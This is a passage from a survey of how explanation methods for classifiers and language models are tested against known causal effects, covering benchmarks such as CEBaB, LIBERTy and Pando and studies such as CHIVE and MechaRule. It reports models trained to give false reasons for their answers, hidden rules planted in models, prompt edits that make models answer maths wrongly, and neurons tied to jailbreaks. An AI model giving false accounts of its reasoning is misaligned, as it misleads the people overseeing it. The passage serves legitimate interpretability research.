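mean of f(image) under do(concept present) − mean of f(image) under do(concept absent)

This is the average causal effect again, except that the context distribution and the ways of adding or removing the concept come from the process that generates the images. The definition assumes that this process can change one concept without changing the others, an assumption that would fail for mutually exclusive concepts.

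Goyal and colleagues' simplest experiment used images of a coloured bar, which the classifier had to label horizontal or vertical. They made colour correlate with direction in the training images, then found the true effect of colour by recolouring the bar in each test image. In a second experiment, they pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, two scenes similar enough that a classifier might use the object as a clue.

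They then estimated the same effects without using their control over the images. They trained a variational autoencoder, the kind of network Xu and colleagues used to alter purchase histories, to generate images with or without the concept. For one estimate, they compared two generated images that differed only in the concept setting. For the other, they compared a real image with a generated version in which they switched the concept. The last column of the table gives the plain difference in output between images with and without the concept.

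| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Two generated images | Real and generated | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
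| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The gap in the first row is due entirely to confounding. The classifier does not use colour, but 60% of red bars are horizontal and only 40% of green ones are, so any classifier that identifies direction correctly will produce a gap of about 0.20 between the colours.

Comparing two generated images gave estimates within about 0.06 of the true effect in both experiments, while comparing a real image with a generated one gave errors as large as 0.35. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be the same problem as rewriting a text only once, since only one of the two images has been through the generator. On a set of coloured digits, both comparisons gave estimates within 0.005 of the true effect, so the problem doesn't always occur.

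They also tested photographs of celebrities, where nobody knows the true effect of blonde hair on a classifier that predicts gender. As a reference, they used a stronger image generator to change the hair in real photographs. Comparing real images with generated ones gave estimates within about 0.01 of the reference, while comparing two generated images gave estimates up to 0.09 away. But the reference also compares real photographs with altered ones, so the first method may agree with it more closely partly because they share that design.

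When the true effect is unknown, Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the generator. The first is a placebo test with a random concept, which gave an estimate of 0.003. The second uses a concept that must have a large effect, the class label. Changing one digit into another gave an estimate of 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. An investigator could apply the second check to text, since a rewriter that can't change a sentiment classifier's output by turning praise into abuse is unlikely to measure subtler effects well.

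These experiments test how well a method estimates how large an effect an already chosen concept has, but not whether the method can find the concept.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Researchers can't change one aspect of a review as easily as they can recolour a bar, so *CEBaB* paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. It asked them to change or remove one aspect of each review (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave everything else alone. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The result was 15,089 texts. For each text, five other workers labelled every aspect and gave a star rating.

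In 99% of the edits, a majority of these workers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. But the edits were often extensive. On a scale where 0 means no change, the distances between original and edited texts cluster around 0.28 and 0.77. The labels would show whether an edit to what a review says about the food had also changed what it says about the service, but not whether the edit had made the review longer or angrier.

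The star ratings make it possible to compare what causes the model's predictions with what causes people's ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and the rating predicted by BERT, a language model trained on the reviews, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT seems to react to service more strongly than people do.

To score an explanation method, *CEBaB* compares the change that the method predicts for each pair of texts with the actual change in the model's output. Each change is a list of numbers, one for each star rating, and *CEBaB* measures the distance between the two lists in three ways. Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the changes, and the norm difference depends only on their sizes, so a method that predicted the exact opposite of every change would have the worst possible cosine distance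 but a perfect norm difference. Euclidean distance depends on both direction and size.

The best method in 2022 was a crude baseline. To predict the effect of improving the service in a review, it found a different review with good service and the same values for the other aspects, then compared the model's outputs for the two. None of the published methods did clearly better, though several were not given the direction of the change.

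### Generating a counterfactual or finding one

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could write the missing counterfactuals. They prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and hold the others fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, on *CEBaB*'s human edits.

Generating counterfactuals is slow, so they developed a faster method that searches existing reviews for a match. They trained a network to place each review close to its generated counterfactuals and far from versions with the wrong aspect changed. The table gives errors averaged over the three distances, five sentiment models and 24 kinds of edit.

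| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one counterfactual | Error with the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match found by the trained network | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on the other aspects (the *CEBaB* baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value of the aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

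Generated counterfactuals were clearly better, but the table makes matching look worse than it would be for estimating an average effect. The average of ten random reviews gave a lower error (0.54) than a single review matched on the other aspects (0.58), which suggests that much of the error comes from the peculiarities of individual reviews. *CEBaB* scores the prediction for each review separately, so those errors do not cancel. They would largely cancel in an average over hundreds of reviews, leaving only systematic errors.

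Gat and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness, which a method meets if it ranks one effect above another only when the first is truly larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet it, while methods that use only observed data can rank effects wrongly if there is a hidden confounder. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the same average output as the true ones. A rewriter that adds anger whenever it adds a refund doesn't satisfy that condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to its rankings.

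### Doubts about human edits

The success of T5 points to a weakness in the benchmark. T5 learned from the same kind of human edits that *CEBaB* treats as correct, so it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as the meaning of the edits. If annotators tend to add an exclamation mark when they edit a review to describe better service, a method that also adds one will score better, even though this is an off-target change.

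*LIBERTy* makes the related criticism that human-written counterfactuals only approximate the effects they are supposed to reveal. It also objects that *CEBaB* contains only short restaurant reviews and four concepts with simple relationships. Its own datasets, on disease detection, job applications and workplace violence, again consist of generated text. For each text, a causal model sets the concepts, such as a job applicant's experience. A language model then writes the text from those concepts, a template and an author persona. To create the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, update any others that depend on it, and have the language model write the text again with the same template, persona and random values.

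On these datasets, the best methods overall used matching, with text representations from a model trained on the same dataset. Generated counterfactuals had performed best on *CEBaB*, so the ranking of methods may depend partly on who wrote the reference texts. Other differences could also explain the reversal. For example, changing one concept in *LIBERTy* can change others, and a generator has to get those changes right too.

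The true effects in *LIBERTy* are exact for the process that generates its texts, but they measure a different quantity from the refund experiment. If a change of age also changes an applicant's experience, the measured effect includes the influence of both. The true effect also includes any off-target changes the language model makes while writing, because the model is part of the process. *LIBERTy* therefore calls its counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold.

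### Decision trees trained into language models

In all these benchmarks, someone names the concept in advance. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues instead hid a rule in a model and asked an investigating agent to work out what it was. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes/no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each input describes ten fields, such as the car's colour and price. A randomly drawn decision tree determines the correct answer by testing between one and four of these fields, and the number it tests is the tree's depth.

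The agent receives ten random inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule based on them, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that the rule predicts correctly. A second score, field F1, reaches 100% only if the proposed rule includes all the relevant fields and no others.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give a false reason that cites only irrelevant fields, and the rest to answer without reasons. Some agents received the model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" for each of the ten inputs. Others received scores from RelP, a method that uses the model's internals to estimate how much each field contributed. The table also includes results for a program that takes a vote among the decision trees that fit the ten answers. Each cell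 gives accuracy, then field F1.

| Information used with the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0%, 61.6% | 73.0%, 60.1% | 75.0%, 64.2% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4%, 65.7% | 81.8%, 80.5% | 73.1%, 56.2% |
| RelP scores | 79.7%, 78.4% | 79.4%, 75.7% | 78.7%, 75.6% |
| None, but using the tree-voting program | 77.1%, 68.0% | 76.3%, 66.6% | 78.5%, 70.7% |

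True explanations helped the most, while false ones made the agent slightly worse than if it had not asked. RelP was the best source when the models gave no reasons, but with false explanations it was only about as accurate as the voting program, which doesn't use the model's internals. The voting program did have an advantage, because it used the fact that the rule was a decision tree. RelP may therefore have beaten the plain agent partly because GPT-5.1 used the ten answers poorly.

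Without explanations or other help, the agent's accuracy fell as the rules became more complicated, from 94.4% at depth 1 to 83.9% at depth 2, 64.5% at depth 3 and 57.2% at depth 4. No method could reliably recover a depth-4 rule from ten yes/no answers alone, because they contain at most 10 bits of information. Identifying which four of the ten fields matter takes 7.7 bits, and the agent would then have to learn which of the tree's 16 branches lead to "yes".

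*Pando* mainly tests the form of a rule, by checking the fields the rule names and the answers it predicts. It doesn't measure the size of any effect, and a rule can depend on a condition whose average effect is zero. For example, a depth-2 tree can answer "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, like the earlier model with s and z. Each condition then has an average effect of zero if the other holds for half the inputs.

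The agents also couldn't choose their queries, so *Pando* doesn't test perturbation. An investigator who could edit the inputs would start with one car and change each field in turn, which takes 11 queries. If the model followed its rule exactly, changing a field outside the rule would never alter the answer. In a deep tree, changing a relevant field might alter the answer for about half of all cars. Running the test on three cars would then take 33 queries and detect each relevant field about seven times in eight.

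### Rules added through instructions

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules without training any models. He asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to explain thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model first rated its topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or positive they were. A program added an instruction to the prompt for an explanation whenever the topic's ratings met the planted condition.

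The simplest rule requires a single sentence unless the topic has the top rating for commonness. A harder one requires several paragraphs if commonness is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3. The hardest requires convoluted language if the topic's interdisciplinarity rating is 1, 3 or 5, a condition that no single range of ratings can describe. Sovrano scored the answers on features such as length, readability and subjectivity. This gave 14 pairs for each model, each consisting of a planted condition and a feature it affects.

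SHAP ranks the properties by importance but can't produce rules. Rule extraction with a decision tree produced hundreds of rules for each model, none of which exactly matched a planted one. RuleFit, which collects candidate rules from many trees and keeps those that are useful in a regression, did better. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP's rankings to favour rules about important properties. The table shows how often each method put an exact match, or for SHAP a relevant property, at the top of its list, averaged over the five models.

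| Planted condition | SHAP (property only) | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two properties together | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Including separated ranges | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Across all five models, RuleSHAP ranked an exact match first for 40 of the 70 pairs, and RuleFit did so for 22. The two methods were almost equally good at identifying which topics would trigger the instruction. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the median score of the top rule was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleSHAP is therefore better mainly at stating the condition exactly. This matters for causal testing because an investigator who has the wrong threshold will make edits that don't switch the rule on or off.

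The experiment only weakly tests whether a reported rule exists. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and Sovrano doesn't measure how many of them were false. One highly ranked rule about the length of GPT-4o's answers combined the correct condition on commonness and positivity with an unnecessary one on interdisciplinarity.

It also doesn't test effect sizes. RuleSHAP doesn't send edited prompts to the model. When SHAP needs the output for an altered set of ratings, Sovrano uses the result from the most similar topic in the data, so properties that tend to occur together can still be confused. He could have measured the true effect of each instruction by submitting every topic with and without it, then compared that effect with the weight RuleSHAP gave the rule.

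### From planted rules to learned ones

Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are informative because methods that struggle in a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is plausible, but ordinary rules can be easier in some ways. Every branch of a *Pando* tree tests all the relevant fields, so the effect of one field can depend on all the others. A classifier that labels almost any comment containing "idiot" as toxic has learned a much simpler rule, and ten well-chosen edits might reveal it.

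Success is harder to generalise. *Pando*'s models learned from 100,000 examples of a single, consistent rule, and Zhong and colleagues kept only those with a validation accuracy above 95%. Ordinary training data contains many overlapping clues of different strengths, and nobody knows which ones a model has learned. The numbers in *Pando*'s inputs are also drawn from uniform distributions over fixed ranges, which leaves little of the confounding that made the refund rule look strong. A method that works well on *Pando* could still attribute the effect of angry words to refunds in real reviews.

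Even the planted rule may not describe the model completely. *Pando* claims only that its trees provide a known answer for the inputs tested, not that its models encode their decisions as trees. Planting a correlation in training data offers less certainty, because the model may not learn to use it. Goyal and colleagues' classifier ignored colour in the 60/40 images, and DISCO planted a phrase that may also have had no effect on the model. The true effect was more certain in RATE's tests with added typos, where there was good reason to expect an effect of zero.

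Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on models with no added instructions. On new topics, the rules it found for Llama 3.1 8B predicted the direction of the change correctly 97% of the time on average. That is good evidence of a stable pattern, but a confounded association can be just as stable, and there was no planted answer to check the rules against.

An investigator could combine the two kinds of test by adding a known effect to a model that learned its rules through ordinary training. Suppose she puts the refund classifier inside a program that, when a review mentions a refund, changes 40% of the labels that aren't already negative to "negative". The share of reviews mentioning a refund that are labeled negative should rise from 75% to 85%, and the effect from 0.20 to 0.30. If the estimated effect rises by less, some of her edits are probably failing to add the mention. The test wouldn't reveal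 every fault. For example, if her edits also make the reviews angrier, both estimates will be too high.

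## Rules measured in current language models

Language models answer in free text, so testing a rule about a model requires a yes/no question about each answer, such as whether it recommends an ineffective treatment. An investigator can then count the answers in two arms, as she did with the refund reviews. In 2025 and 2026, researchers derived many kinds of rules from language models, but not all of them edited prompts to test their rules, and some who did had no matched second arm.

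### Removing a retrieved document

Some edits require no rewriting. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves documents from a collection and adds them to the language model's prompt. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) extract rules about which documents are present. In their running example, the system retrieves three documents about Long COVID, and the model recommends an ineffective treatment whenever document 2 is in the prompt. To break the rule's condition, they delete document 2 and keep the question, the instructions and the other documents. The prompt gets shorter and later documents move up, but the remaining wording doesn't change, so the edit doesn't need a paraphrase control.

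A rule is valid only if it holds for every combination of the other documents. For a rule that document 2 leads the model to recommend an ineffective treatment, the model must do so in all four of the eight combinations that contain document 2. Ten documents could require 1,024 queries. To reduce this number, the algorithm starts with all the documents and removes more at each stage. If the model gives good advice with only documents 1 and 3, no rule about either document alone can hold, so the algorithm skips the smaller combinations of those two. If document 2 alone decides the answer, the algorithm needs five queries instead of eight.

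These rules say when a document's presence is sufficient for an output, so a rule can hold for a document whose average effect is small. If the model gave bad advice whenever it had any document, each document's effect would be 0.25, averaged equally over the four combinations of the other two documents. Rorseth and colleagues also search for omission rules, such as "whenever document 2 is absent, the model recommends an effective treatment". If a document's presence always leads to bad advice and its absence always prevents it, its average effect on bad advice is exactly 1. To measure a smaller effect, the investigator would have to run the queries that the algorithm skipped.

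Requiring a rule to hold without exception works best if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If each prompt had a 95% chance of producing bad advice, a rule covering four combinations would pass 81% of the time. A rule about one document out of ten covers 512 combinations and would almost never pass. Each rule also applies only to one question and one set of retrieved documents, so testing every combination doesn't show whether document 2 would have the same effect on another question.

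### Experiments on one prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, account for randomness in a model's responses by sampling many responses to each prompt. Their system, CHIVE, sampled 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for unexpected behaviour that appeared in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt and wrote a yes/no question to identify it. An investigating agent edited the prompt about 10 to 15 times and sampled 30 new responses each time. To measure the effect of each edit, another model answered the same yes/no question about the new responses.

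For one prompt, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a 50-line animation script. It misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", 1 of 30 answers contained the error. The binomial estimator gives an effect of 0.83 for the original names, and Newcombe's interval runs from 0.62 to 0.92. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so renaming alone doesn't explain the change.

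This is a good estimate of an effect in one context. The interval covers the randomness in Gemma's answers but not the variation between scripts. To estimate the average effect over scripts, an investigator could rename the parameters in 200 scripts and query each version once.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the rate of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15, and they excluded claims in between. With 30 answers in each arm, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 percentage points. Chance would very rarely produce a 50-point change, but a real change of 30 points could appear as 15 or less about one time in ten.

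They also tried to remove claims that depended on accidental features of an edit. A second agent received only a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and made it again. About 90% of the claims survived. A further filter removed edits that had changed several things, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma. Repeating the edit is useful because it tests another way of meeting or breaking the condition. They still compared edited prompts with the unedited prompt rather than a paraphrase, though the edits behind the false claims show that many changes to these prompts had little effect.

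### Predicting the result of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether explanations help someone predict these results. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked how likely each claim about Gemma was to be true. It gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one 81.4% of the time. They then let it use three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the tools helped, with figures between 80.8% and 81.2%. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions considerably worse.

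The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma called a function with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default value of an unrelated function in the prompt. The tool's descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't affect the call, but in the experiment it did.

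Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. On new claims, including some from a different source of prompts, both scored within 3 percentage points of Opus 4.8 on the same measure. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about both models, each predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so the high scores don't show that the models could observe the causes of their own answers.

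### Learning strategies from many edits

To find rules that apply to many prompts, *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of many edits in a "constitution", a list of which strategies tend to produce a chosen behaviour and which don't. Each edit adds, removes or replaces one concept and adjusts the grammar to fit. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in "a man and his son" also changes "his" to "her".

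The experiments used three tasks: getting a model to answer in fewer than 50 words, making it answer mathematics problems wrongly, and making an image generator produce pictures that don't match the prompt. The ten models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Imagen 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed edits, which were then tested on each target model. This gave about 2,500 usable edits for the word-limit task, 400 for mathematics and 1,200 for image generation. An algorithm repeatedly revised a constitution so that a language model reading it could better predict which edits would succeed. For GPT-5 on mathematics, prediction accuracy on held-out edits rose from 69% to 76%.

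The constitutions also helped when Kalibhat and colleagues edited new prompts, using up to four edits in a row. The edits made GPT-5 answer 13% of the mathematics problems wrongly without a constitution and 62% with one. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 10% to 87%. The paper describes the average improvement over all models and tasks as 1.86 times, but its table shows an average increase of about 186%, which makes the new rate 2.86 times the old one. The o4-mini result, an increase of 768%, contributes heavily to this average.

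Both arms in this comparison contain edited prompts, so the difference measures how much the constitution helps the editor, not the effect of any one strategy. Kalibhat and colleagues report that distractor variables, which aren't needed to solve a problem, confuse GPT-5 but have little effect on o4-mini or the Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5's constitution recommends adding a distractor, while o4-mini's lists an unused variable among the bad strategies. But separate searches produced the two constitutions, and neither gives an effect size. A better test would add the same unused variable to the same problems and compare each model's errors with and without it.

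### Chains of rewrites

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, tried to recover a whole network of rules. They studied Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on medical diagnosis, film reviews and choosing the better of two answers. Each model proposed the concepts it would use to distinguish the labels, then recorded which labels each concept supported in each text. For example, it might record that a headache supports both migraine and sinusitis.

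The model then rewrote each text in a chain of 11 steps. At each step, it tried to strengthen or weaken the link between each concept and a randomly chosen label. To weaken the link between sensitivity to light and migraine, it could replace "a strong headache that gets worse in the light" with "a strong headache since this morning". The procedure accepted a rewrite if it changed the intended concept and no more than one or two others. If a rewrite failed, the model could try up to five more times. Each original text could yield up to 11 new texts per concept.

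A causal discovery algorithm used the accepted texts to draw a graph of which concepts affect one another and the prediction. There was no correct graph to compare it with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts with arrows into the prediction predicted it well. In cross-validation, these concepts predicted Gemini's diagnoses with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for other sets of concepts. For film reviews, the figures were 80% and 77%. In a separate test on held-out texts, adding the rewritten texts to the training data also improved predictions.

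Those results are weaker evidence of causation than the word "graph" suggests. The method only allows arrows from concepts to the prediction, but a model that has already reached a diagnosis of migraine may be more likely to record a headache as evidence for it. The records also state which label each concept supports, so we should expect them to predict the label. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's judgments of its own texts could affect later stages.

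An investigator could use the chains to estimate effects more directly by comparing the predictions before and after each accepted rewrite, keeping the direction of each change, and averaging the results for each concept. She would still have to account for off-target changes, since changing even one or two extra concepts per step could add up over a chain of 11.

### Agreement without edits

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) extract rules without changing any inputs. Their method, ARGO, generates rubrics, which are lists of criteria for choosing the better of two answers. A language model uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favours rubrics whose judgments agree with a reward model's. When the reward model had been trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubrics agreed with it on about 76% of held-out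 pairs. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached only about 64%.

One rubric describes this reward model as favoring concrete content, even with minor inaccuracies, and a confident tone. This description could help researchers decide what to investigate, but its agreement with the model's scores doesn't show that confidence raises them. If more complete answers also tend to be more confident, the reward model might be responding only to completeness.

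Sodhi and colleagues also describe a reward model for web pages that scored a page with broken buttons above another page, which they attribute to the first page's stronger visual layout. To test that explanation, an investigator could give both pages the same layout and see whether the difference in scores disappears. Repairing the buttons could also reveal whether working buttons affect the score at all.

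### Disabling neurons

In all these studies, the researchers either edited the input or left it unchanged. MechaRule, introduced by Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, changes the model's internal activity instead, so it needs access to the model's internals and isn't a black-box method.

MechaRule first uses RuleSHAP, the method tested earlier on planted instructions, to find rules that separate a model's successes from its failures. For arithmetic, a rule might be that the first number is divisible by 3. MechaRule then takes problems the model initially answered correctly and groups them by whether they match the rule. A neuron in this study is one of the numbers that a layer's feed-forward part adds to the model's running calculation. MechaRule disables a neuron by replacing its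 value with a baseline, such as its average, and counts how many answers become wrong in each group.

Testing every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so MechaRule disables them in groups and divides a group further only if it might contain an influential neuron. Compared with exhaustive searches, it found 97.0% of the neurons with the largest effects using about 2% of the computation. It then learns a new rule for each neuron, predicting which answers will change when that neuron is disabled.

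Sovrano and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen2-7B-Instruct and GPT-J-6B, on arithmetic and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They found 1,749 influential neurons across six combinations of model and task. For 399 of them, the new rule's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual changes on held-out cases, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The other 1,350 also affected the behaviour, but they found no rule that predicted when this accurately.

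### Effects and predictions

The table compares the six designs. Its last column includes measures of variation as well as confidence intervals.

| Study | Rule type | Edit | Context distribution | Comparison arm | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rorseth and colleagues | Documents present or absent → output | Delete documents | All combinations of documents for one question | Document absent, if omission rules are tested too | None in the rule, which must hold without exception |
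| Karvonen and colleagues | Feature of a prompt → behaviour | Targeted change to the prompt | One prompt at a time | Unedited prompt | Thresholds for changes in rate; intervals for gains from tools |
| Kalibhat and colleagues | List of editing strategies | Add, remove or replace a concept | Prompts from three datasets | Edits made without the constitution | Spread of success rates |
| Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues | Graph of concepts | Chain of rewrites | Texts reached by accepted rewrites | Other sets of concepts, used as predictors | Results across cross-validation splits |
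| Sodhi and colleagues | Rubric | None | Pairs of answers from two user populations | None | Spread of agreement across rubrics |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Condition under which a neuron matters | Replace a neuron's value | Inputs with the same initial outcome | Inputs that don't match the rule | Confidence bounds in the search |

Only CHIVE directly estimates the effect of changing a rule's condition in the input. It does so for one prompt at a time, averaging over the model's random answers rather than over contexts. Rorseth and colleagues' method could give an average effect over combinations of documents if it ran every query. Kalibhat and colleagues' comparison estimates the average effect of using a constitution, but the strategies inside the constitution only predict which edits will work. The graphs and ARGO's rubrics are also tested only as predictors. MechaRule estimates average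 effects too, but of disabling neurons.

### When internal and input interventions disagree

Suppose an engineer finds that disabling one neuron in the refund classifier changes many labels on reviews that mention a refund but few on other reviews. This seems to agree with the input experiment, which found that mentioning a refund had an effect of 0.20. To check whether both results reflect the same process, she can add and delete the mention again with the neuron disabled. If the effect falls from 0.20 to 0.05, most of it probably depends on that neuron. If it stays at 0.20, the neuron affects the labels in some other way.

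The internal result could come entirely from confounding. Of the original reviews labelled negative, 80 of the 90 that mention refunds are angry, compared with 16 of the 40 that don't. If a neuron responded only to angry wording, and disabling it changed the label of every angry review and no calm one, the label would change for 89% of the reviews with a mention and 40% of the others. The neuron would look strongly connected to refunds, although adding or deleting a mention wouldn't affect it. Disabling the neuron is an intervention, but it doesn't remove the confounding, because the reviews are still grouped by whether they already mentioned refunds.

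Conversely, adding the mention might change many labels even though disabling any single neuron changes none, because several neurons carry the same information and can compensate for one another. Disabling them together might then reveal the effect. Replacing a neuron's value can also put the model into an internal state that no real input produces, which is the same problem as an off-distribution input. None of these conflicts would overturn a well-controlled input experiment, because the rule is a claim about what happens when the input changes.
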